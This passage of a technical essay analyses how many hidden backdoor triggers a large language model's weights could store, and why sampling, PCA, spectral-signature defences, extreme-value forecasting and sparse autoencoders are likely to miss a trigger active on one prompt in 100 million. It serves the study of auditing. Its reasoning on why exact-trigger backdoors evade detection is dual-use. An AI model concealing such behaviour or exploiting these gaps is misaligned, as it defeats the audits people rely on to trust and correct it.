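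The bound applies to designs that must cover a range of tasks, and a single task may need far fewer neurons. For example, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction that computes the AND of every possible pair of inputs. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two of its inputs are. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the neurons that receive both inputs. Even if the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows only as the square root of their number, apart from logarithmic factors. So n neurons can cover on the order of n⁴ pairs, more than Adler and Shavit's n²/log n. The two results are compatible because "every pair" takes little information to specify, and the network needs no parameters to record which pairs to compute.

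The counting argument applies to arbitrary triggers. A thousand random passwords share no pattern, so the network must use parameter bits to store each one. A rule such as "any date after 2027" covers an unlimited number of triggers but might take very few bits.

The bound is also somewhat looser if only the set of ANDs matters, not their order at the output. The logarithm can then drop out, which leaves a limit on the order of n². Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest results may overstate the constraint for such tasks.

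### Do networks get anywhere near this limit?

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit. When no input takes part in too many ANDs, their method assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both inputs to every neuron in the set. With a bias of −1, each of these neurons receives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 or less otherwise, so only a true AND gets through the ReLU. Averaging over the set reduces stray signals from other sets that partly overlap it. The full construction needs on the order of √m·log m neurons, and many such stages can be chained without errors building up.

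It is designed for at most two active inputs, however. For v active inputs, the network must be larger by a factor on the order of v·2ᵛ·log m, and v·2ᵛ is about 21 million when v is 20. The rival construction is also very wide in practice. If the inputs aren't in superposition, its width grows only as the eighth power of a logarithm, but Shi and colleagues calculate that this comes to about 25 billion for a million inputs, before constant factors. A million inputs form about 500 billion pairs, so this is only about 20 times fewer neurons than using one per pair.

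Researchers differ somewhat on how to compare the two approaches. Adler and Shavit say that, for circuits with many layers, the rival approach uses a width of about m^(2/3) for m features, while theirs uses √m·log m. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a width of 8,192 would then support about 740,000 features under the rival approach and 67 million under theirs. Shi and colleagues caution against such a ranking because the theorems cover different tasks, numbers of layers and kinds of error.

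It is harder to tell whether training finds these solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. Its error was lower than that of a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a noisy connection around the neurons, which unintentionally mixed the inputs together and changed the task the network was learning. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

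*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) left out the mixing and changed how training scored errors. Suppose a network can either handle one of two inputs perfectly and miss the other, with errors of 0 and 1, or share its neurons and make an error of 0.75 on both. Sharing gives a larger total than dropping an input when the errors are squared (about 1.13 against 1), but a smaller total when they are raised to the fourth power (0.63 against 1), so switching to fourth powers makes training favour sharing. The network trained this way did share its neurons. Shi and colleagues report that it used 5 to 7 of its 50 neurons for each input, and that each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. In every pair of inputs tested, moving one input's pattern of activity onto the other's neurons made the network produce the other's output.

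This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition under the right conditions. Adler and Shavit also report that later work found their routing method in small networks trained in the ordinary way. But language models train on a different loss from the two in the ReLU experiments, and none of these results shows how close a large model comes to the limit.

A combination can be readable inside a model without the model using it. Shi and colleagues note that suitable untrained random networks already make the AND of any two inputs readable with a small error. An auditor could therefore find a direction for "this phrase together with this date" in a model that has never used the combination. To show that the model uses it, the auditor would have to change the activation along that direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

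### How much the weights can hold

Adler and Shavit's bound depends on how many bits a parameter carries. Large models commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, but training doesn't use all of them as memory. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many it does use. They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carries 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per sequence. Since the sequences have no pattern, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

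The measurement relies on the fact that a model that gives a sequence probability p can be used to compress it to −log₂ p bits. A model that has memorised nothing needs 704 bits for a sequence, so one that needs only 100 has stored 604 bits about it. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the whole training set and kept enlarging the set until the total levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

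At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would hold about 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits. If 0.1% of that capacity went to concealed behaviour, and each pair of trigger and resulting behaviour took 1,000 bits, the model could hold about 250,000 pairs.

Both the 0.1% and the 1,000 bits are assumptions. A random twelve-letter password carries about 56 bits, so 1,000 bits leave room for a fairly elaborate behaviour. A trigger that switches on something the model can already do, such as writing insecure code, might need no more than 100 bits, which would raise the count to 2.5 million. At 10,000 bits per pair, the count would be 25,000.

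The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is also less certain than it looks. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on random data in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 70 billion means extrapolating at least 3,500-fold. *Linger and Lose* (2026) used a similar method on models that had learned facts about invented people, and found 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter at 10 and 25 million parameters but only 2.5 to 2.7 at 50 million. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a family of small transformers stored only 0.78 bits per parameter when memorising random labels.

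Another widely used estimate comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured how many bits of factual knowledge models retain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines their result with that of Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate depends on how often a fact appeared in training, which bears directly on rare triggers. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that they found 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times, but only 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times.

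The table keeps the assumptions of 0.1% and 1,000 bits and varies only the capacity.

| What the models memorised | Measured by | Bits per parameter | Pairs in a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 250,000 |
| Facts about invented people | *Linger and Lose* | 2.5–3.3 | 175,000–230,000 |
| Facts met 1,000 times | Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 140,000 |
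| Facts met 100 times | Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 | 70,000 |
| Random labels | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 55,000 |

Estimates of capacity differ by less than a factor of five, while reasonable guesses about how many bits a pair takes differ by a factor of a hundred. Better measurements of capacity would therefore barely narrow the answer. Knowing how many bits a model uses for one working backdoor would help more.

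An experiment on adapters comes close to the worked example at a smaller scale. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that people train on top of a finished model, which stays fixed. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) attached an adapter with 1.15 million parameters to a model with 1.5 billion, an addition of less than 0.1%. The adapter stored 94% of the information in 3,200 random sequences of 704 bits each. This supports the idea that a very small part of a model can hold thousands of arbitrary items. However, the adapter was trained only to store these sequences, so we can't tell from this result whether the model could have stored this much and still behaved normally.

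The amount stored also depended on the kind of training. Tan and colleagues planted random numbers as secrets in a task's training data. The adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones when it was trained to imitate the answers. It stored none when it was trained by reinforcement, which rewards good answers among those the model itself produces, because the model rarely or never produced a secret that could be rewarded. An arbitrary trigger with an arbitrary response would presumably be just as hard to plant by reinforcement alone. The number of triggers that would fit is a separate question from how much training it takes to plant one by imitation.

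Storing a model's weights less precisely can reduce how much information they hold. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found almost no loss at 8 bits per parameter, but a fall in capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter when the weights were stored at 4 bits. *Linger and Lose* found that models with very low precision lost most of their information about particular individuals but retained the standard phrasing around those facts. A concealed password is more like a fact about an individual than like standard phrasing, so heavy compression might damage a backdoor before it noticeably harmed the model's fluency. However, none of these experiments included a backdoor, and an attacker who expected the compression could train the model with it in mind.

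### Which limit comes first

For arbitrary triggers, the capacity of the weights limits how many concepts a model can store long before the number of available directions does. Even if the model's entire memory were used for pairs of 1,000 bits each, it could hold only about 250 million. A single layer with 8,192 dimensions can fit at least a billion times as many directions if any two may overlap by up to 0.1. Interference between rarely active features hardly changes this.

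The limits on computing and on memory are much the same, because Adler and Shavit also base their argument on the number of bits in the parameters. If each parameter stores 3.6 bits, 70 billion parameters could specify at most about 8 billion arbitrary ANDs, at roughly 31 bits per AND. A trigger that must recognise a long password and set off a particular behaviour would need more bits, so fewer would fit.

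Widening the residual stream without adding parameters would therefore do little to increase the number of arbitrary backdoors a model could store. The existing parameters have far more room than an attacker is likely to need. A 1,000-bit pair would use about one 250-millionth of the model's memory.

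## A behaviour too rare to sample: what tests and statistics can see

Suppose a model contains a feature that is active on one prompt in 100 million (10⁸). When active, it makes the model write insecure code and adds a vector to the residual stream that is 10% as long as an ordinary activation. Such a feature would take up a negligible part of the model's memory, so none of the limits on storage or computation rule it out. An auditor's chance of finding it depends on how much they already know about it.

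### Testing the replies

If the auditor runs a million prompts from the same mix as ordinary use, the chance that at least one activates the feature is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000, or about 1%. The auditor would need 69 million prompts for an even chance and 300 million for a 95% chance.

A million prompts without a bad reply are therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. If bad replies occur at a rate of p per prompt, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean prompts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For a million prompts the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 300 times the feature's actual rate.

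A billion prompts in deployment would activate the feature about ten times on average. The chance that none would activate it is about 1 in 22,000. This gap in scale between testing and deployment is normal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

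False alarms make a rare behaviour even harder to detect. An automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms in a million prompts.

A rate of one in 10⁸ depends on the mix of prompts as well as the model. An unusual phrase in an unusual setting might trigger a behaviour at about that rate. A random 64-bit string, one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, is even less likely to appear by chance than the twelve-letter password discussed earlier, so tests that find nothing provide no evidence that such a trigger is absent. But someone who knows the string can trigger the behaviour as often as they like.

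### Looking for an unknown direction

An auditor who can record activations could try to detect the feature as an unusual direction in them, without judging any replies. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of coordinates varies together, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.

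A simple model shows how rare a feature can be before PCA misses it. In this model, everything else in the activation is noise with the same variance σ² in each of the d directions. The feature adds a vector of length a on a fraction p of tokens, which raises the variance along its own direction by about p·a². With unlimited data, PCA would find that direction, because no other has a variance above σ². In a finite sample, some directions look more variable than others by chance. When there are as many samples as dimensions, the leading direction in pure noise appears to have four times its true variance.

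Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, calculated how large a real excess must be to stand out. With n samples, and variances in units of σ², the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if some true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(d/n). The feature's direction has a true eigenvalue of 1 + p·a²/σ², so the condition is

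p·a²/σ² > √(d/n)

The change at this threshold is abrupt. Below it, the leading direction in a large sample is almost perpendicular to the feature, so it gives practically no information about the feature. At twice the threshold frequency, the cosine between them is about 0.87.

In a layer with d = 8,192, a noise vector is about 90.5σ long. A feature with 10% of that length has a strength a of about 9σ, so a²/σ² is about 82. With a billion tokens, √(d/n) is 0.0029, and the feature must be active on more than about 1 token in 29,000. The table gives the threshold for other sample sizes.

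| Tokens sampled | Lowest frequency PCA can detect | Active tokens in the sample at that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 in 900 | 1,100 |
| 10⁹ | 1 in 29,000 | 35,000 |
| 10¹² | 1 in 900,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10¹³ | 1 in 2.9 million | 3.5 million |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100 million | 120 million |

Suppose the auditor records one token from each of a billion prompts, and always picks the token on which the invented feature would be active. The feature is active on about ten of the sampled tokens. These raise the variance along its direction by less than one part in a million, about 3,500 times too little for PCA to detect. Even in a sample of ten trillion tokens, roughly the size of a large model's training text, the feature would be 35 times too rare for PCA to detect. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the frequency, so a feature ten times rarer needs a hundred times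 as many tokens.

Strength helps detection more than frequency does, because the required sample falls with the fourth power of the strength, a. But a feature active on one token in 10⁸ would need a vector about six times as long as an ordinary activation to be detectable in a billion tokens. An auditor could find a feature that large by sorting the activations by length.

### What the noise model leaves out

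Baik and colleagues proved their result for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (2008) describes later proofs that cover real and non-Gaussian data. The assumption that noise has equal variance in every direction is the larger idealisation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) confirmed that a few coordinates in small transformers have a scale orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as others had found in large transformers. Guda's low participation ratios likewise indicate that a few directions hold much of the variance.

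A feature is harder to detect if it lies mostly in directions where the noise variance is high, and easier if it lies in low-variance directions and the auditor first rescales every direction to equal variance. If the noise variance along the feature's direction were a hundredth of the average, the detection threshold for a billion tokens would fall to about 1 in 2.9 million, which is still 35 times too high for the invented feature. The auditor would also need a clean reference sample for the rescaling, because using the variances of the suspect sample would even out the variance that the feature adds.

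The model also treats tokens as independent, although neighbouring tokens in a text are not, and treats all other features as noise without structure. In a real layer, thousands of harmless features are common enough to produce excess variance too, so a feature above the threshold would still be one of many directions to examine, probably blended with others. Both simplifications make the auditor's task look easier than it is.

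Sparse autoencoders, like PCA, can look for unknown directions. They rely on few features being active at once, but the dictionaries they learn can also miss features that are too rare.

### When the auditor knows the direction

An auditor who already has the feature's direction can easily detect the feature by projecting each activation onto that direction and looking for high values. On ordinary tokens the projections vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and on an active token the projection is about 9σ. A cut-off at 7σ would catch about 98% of active tokens and raise about one false alarm per trillion tokens. With this method the auditor needs only one occurrence, whereas PCA would need about 120 million.

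The difference depends on whether the auditor chooses the direction before or after looking at the data. Every activation, however ordinary, reads about 90σ along its own direction. An auditor who picks the direction afterwards can therefore make any token look extraordinary, so a reading of 9σ along that direction is not evidence of anything unusual. Choosing a direction at random beforehand doesn't help either, because its typical cosine with the feature's direction is 0.011, which reduces the signal from 9σ to 0.1σ.

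In an intermediate case, the auditor knows exactly how ordinary activations vary but not the feature's direction. The natural test measures how far each activation lies from the average. In the noise model, the squared distance averages about 8,192σ², with a standard deviation of 128σ², and the feature adds about 82σ². This gives an AUROC of only about 0.67, compared with almost exactly 1 for a known direction. A feature three times as strong would put its tokens among the few dozen most distant in a billion.

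Because of this contrast, a linear probe can separate two kinds of activation almost perfectly along a direction that nobody could have found from unlabelled activations alone.

In practice, a reading 9 standard deviations above the average may stand out less than it would under a bell curve, because activations have heavier tails. Parulekar and Liu found that a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values, worked much better for their estimates than a Gaussian. If readings along the known direction followed a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom (an illustrative choice), about one ordinary token in 24,000 would lie at least 9 standard deviations above the average. The ten active tokens in a billion would then be mixed in with about 40,000 others, which is far too many for an automatic alarm, though people could still read through them.

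### Spectral signatures of poisoned data

The best-known use of covariance against backdoors was in image classifiers. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) considered an attacker who adds a small mark to some training images and gives them the wrong label. With 250 such images in a dataset with 5,000 images per label, the classifier assigned about 90% of marked test images to the attacker's label, while its accuracy on clean images stayed normal.

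Their defence relies on the marked images sharing a feature that helps the classifier, which training therefore tends to represent as a strong direction in the network's activations. For each label, they took the activations on all the training images, found the direction in which they varied most, and removed the images furthest along it in either direction. After they retrained the network on the rest, its misclassification rate on marked images was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

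Their theorem also shows why this is a poor model for rare triggers. It guarantees that the two groups can be separated if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction and σ² bounds the variance within each group in any direction. For the guarantee to apply, the averages must be about 11σ apart at ε = 5%, and about 24,500σ apart at one in 10⁸, which is 270 times the length of an ordinary activation in our layer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise its constants. But the covariance threshold shows that even a large improvement would not extend the guarantee to the invented feature.

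Attackers also found ways to make poisoned examples less distinctive. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the defence missed all the poisoned images in most of the cases tested. The idea behind the defence is still used, for instance in *SCRUB-FL* (2026) and, for models of computer code, in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). The 2025 paper found that some attacks succeed every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned. Even 1% is a million times more common than the invented feature, although a trigger that is common in the training data can still be rare in use.

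EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, applied related statistics to language models. Its researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer accurately when a prompt contained one set of names and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. They first gave the detectors only activations from the accurate mode. The best detector measured distance from the average in units of ordinary variation and reached a mean AUROC of 0.87. Another detector, which could also use the unlabelled test activations as a batch, reached 0.94. Performance was nearly perfect on most datasets, but all methods struggled on two, one of science questions and one of film-review-style sentiment judgements. The unusual mode was common in the test data, so a batch contained plenty of examples from which to estimate its direction. A batch with one case in 10⁸ would give almost no such help.

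### Estimating the probability of a named output

Some methods can estimate probabilities too small to sample, if the auditor can specify the output they fear. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four of these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random Python tokens ending in a colon, and asked how often the model would rank a particular token first. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to establish the true rates, then chose 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each distribution. Each method was limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for random sampling to turn up most of these tokens even once.

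Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more likely, then correct for the alteration. If an input that produces the target is a thousand times more likely under the altered distribution than under the original, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. One method adjusts the distribution at each input position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score.

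The other two methods extrapolate from activations. The more successful one splits each final activation into a component along a direction chosen for the target token and a remainder. It treats the two as independent and pairs every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The other method, which is the simplest, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

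Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every target. But importance sampling only works if it can find inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random. A trigger that works only when every character is right would pose a similar difficulty, because nearly correct guesses wouldn't raise the score, so the score couldn't guide the search.

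Wu and Hilton's scoring also helped methods that returned zero. Before comparing estimates with the truth, they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu used the same models and data without this adjustment, and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets.

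Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It keeps those that come closest to producing the target, copies them, varies the copies without letting them get further from the target than the level already reached, and repeats. If one in ten activations survives each round, the estimated probability after eight rounds is 10⁻⁸.

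Whether this is an improvement depends on which errors matter more. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, recombination did better because its errors tended to be overestimates. An auditor worried about a catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer that bias. Neither method is precise for individual targets, and both can count activations that no real text would produce.

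*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling by calculating how the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. In random networks 256 neurons wide, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, the estimates had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶. They still outperformed the alternatives down to nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸, close to the rate of the invented feature. However, these were simple networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs. Wu and colleagues expect that trained or maliciously chosen networks would require access to the training history or to the way the weights were selected, and an auditor who suspects a backdoor may have neither.

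### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

A model can also misbehave rarely because its replies are random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

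To estimate such rates with less sampling, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a steering vector to its activations, sampled from that version, and corrected for the change as in importance sampling. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies. It requires access to the weights and a judge that recognises harmful replies. It also requires a known direction, because the steering vector comes from examples of the behaviour.

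The estimates varied greatly with the wording of the request. For one demeaning question about gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² of giving a harmful answer, but for the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³. So a low rate on one prompt is weak evidence that the rate is low on similar prompts. It is even weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, because a backdoored model may behave badly every time the trigger is present and almost never otherwise.

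### Forecasting from the worst prompts seen so far

Jones and colleagues tried to predict from a small test how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment would be. They gave each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no reply in the test shows the behaviour, some prompts are more likely than others to produce it, and the highest elicitation probabilities can indicate a trend.

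The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p does. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line among the highest scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the line predicts a highest probability of 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻³ among 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has halved, so another hundredfold increase in prompts would halve it again, and the predicted highest probability among a million prompts would be about 3%.

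The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. The researchers predicted more accurately how many prompts would exceed a given probability, with a typical error of a factor of 6 or 7. These tests mostly used the probabilities of specific outputs or keywords, which take little computation. A smaller experiment with freely sampled replies also gave accurate forecasts.

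The forecasts extended up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution. Each line depends on only ten points, so a different test set can shift it considerably. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to predict the worst case among unseen prompts, with good results, but their deployment set was little more than twice the size of their evaluation set. Their experiment therefore tests how well the risk estimates carry over to new prompts more than how well they extrapolate to a larger scale.

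Extending the straight line by three orders of magnitude, from a million test prompts to a billion, can account for a feature active on one prompt in 10⁸ only if prompts become more dangerous gradually. The worst prompts in a small test must resemble the still worse ones in a large deployment. This may be roughly true of attempts to talk a model out of a refusal. But a backdoor with an exact trigger creates a separate group of prompts on which the behaviour is almost certain, with no gradual range between them and ordinary prompts. Unless the test includes a prompt from that group, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the fitted line will be the same whether or not the backdoor exists.

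## Claude 3 Sonnet and the rare concepts its feature dictionary missed

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They found millions of features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and secrecy. They also measured how common a concept had to be before a dictionary of a given size was likely to include it, so we can estimate what a much larger dictionary would still miss.

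### How the dictionaries work

The autoencoders read the residual stream halfway through the model. For each entry in the dictionary, an encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives the entry's strength on that token. A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds everything up to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

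squared reconstruction error + 5 × (sum of all strengths)

Here each direction has length 1, and the numbers in an activation have an average square of 1. The second term penalizes using many entries at once.

This penalty also sets a minimum strength for features. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to the activation and overlaps with nothing else. Without an entry for it, the squared error is a². With an entry at strength f, the squared error plus the penalty is (a − f)² + 5f, which is lowest when f = a − 2.5. If a is below 2.5, the best strength is zero, so an entry would be useless however common the feature was. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's width, but in a layer of 8,192 numbers this minimum would be about 2.8% of an activation's length. The invented feature with 10% of that length would exceed the minimum, but the autoencoder would underestimate its strength by more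 than a quarter.

The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead entries, so they presumably regarded most of them as failures. But a working entry for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would also have had a 90% chance of staying inactive in that sample.

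### The missing boroughs

Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* searched for a concept by giving the model a prompt that mentioned it and taking the five features most active on the final token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of the explanation. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted as a match for Feynman, but a version with "especially Richard Feynman" would have just qualified. The 60% figure for London boroughs depends partly on how strictly the judge read the explanations. A borough would also have counted as missing if its feature ranked below the top five.

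The researchers then did the same for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose names with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had an entry, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry was roughly the same in all four categories, slightly below 1 divided by the number of entries in use.

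| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Entries in use | Approximate frequency for an even chance of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain this. In many collections, the nth most common item appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. If a dictionary with N entries in use covers roughly the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/N. A dictionary with ten times as many entries in use would then cover concepts ten times as rare.

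Autoencoders for images can also miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes one for bird photographs that never learned an entry for purple underparts. Very few birds in the collection had purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed them.

### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in 10⁹ tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use, 85 times as many as the largest one had. For a layer of 8,192 numbers, each entry takes 8,192 weights in the encoder and another 8,192 in the decoder, so a billion entries would take about 16 trillion weights, more than 200 times as many as Llama 70B has.

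The compute needed for training would grow even faster. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data would also have to grow 85-fold. Compute is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would grow about 7,300-fold. Dead entries would raise this further, because the dictionary would need 2.9 billion entries in total if 35% stayed in use, and about 19 billion if that share kept falling as it did between the two larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all of Sonnet's features, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet itself.

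The hypothetical feature that is active on one prompt in 100 million may be even rarer per token. If prompts average 1,000 tokens and the feature is active on only one token in each prompt where it appears, it occurs once in 100 billion tokens, and by the rule the dictionary would need 100 billion entries.

This is a long extrapolation from a relation measured on three dictionaries, the largest of which had about 11 times as many entries in use as the smallest. The concepts were also ordinary nouns, and the researchers counted how often their names appeared in text, which is only a proxy for how often the model's features were active.

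The autoencoders were also trained on text much like Sonnet's own training text, so a missing entry could mean either that the concept was rare in the autoencoder's data or that Sonnet represented it weakly. If the first explanation is right, an auditor worried about biological weapons could add more text on biology and get finer entries for it. That would not help find a backdoor trigger unless the auditor had some idea of what the trigger looked like. An attacker planting a backdoor can also make the two sets of training text differ, by training the model on many copies of a phrase that ordinary text never contains. The model could then represent the phrase strongly even though it never appeared in the autoencoder's training text.

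A dictionary can recognise a concept in a form that was absent from its training data. Sonnet's autoencoders were trained without images, but the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge, presumably because the model already represented the text and the pictures with one feature. An autoencoder could not learn a random password this way, because the password has no more familiar form.

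### Olah's dark matter

Anthropic researcher Chris Olah argued in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the missing features might far outnumber the known ones. The largest dictionary had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and could answer questions about which streets cross. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion, each correspondingly rarer.

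Claude also knew who Chris Olah was, but the researchers were a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" feature. The model might also have many extremely rare features that each help it recall one memorised piece of text. Olah called all such features the "dark matter" of neural networks and thought that those below a certain frequency might be effectively impossible to find without a significant breakthrough.

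Olah offered this as an informal idea, and the coffee shops are weaker evidence than they may seem. A model can hold information about a place without having a separate direction for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not state capitals and a feature for New York State would together identify New York City. The dictionary's twelve million entries form about 70 trillion pairs, so a model could distinguish a great many coffee shops using features already in the dictionary. It might also store the facts in its weights and retrieve them in a later layer, where an autoencoder in the middle of the model would not detect them.

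Memorised text and random passwords are better examples of rare features, since an arbitrary string has no obvious parts to build it from. A trigger such as "a tax question asked in French in December" is more like New York City, because it can be built from parts. The dictionary might contain an entry for each part, and none of them would look suspicious. The auditor would have to notice that the combination had an unusual effect.

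### Unexplained variance is a different problem

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same phrase, "dark matter", for the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They tried to predict this error from the original activation with a linear formula, using published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error alone was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

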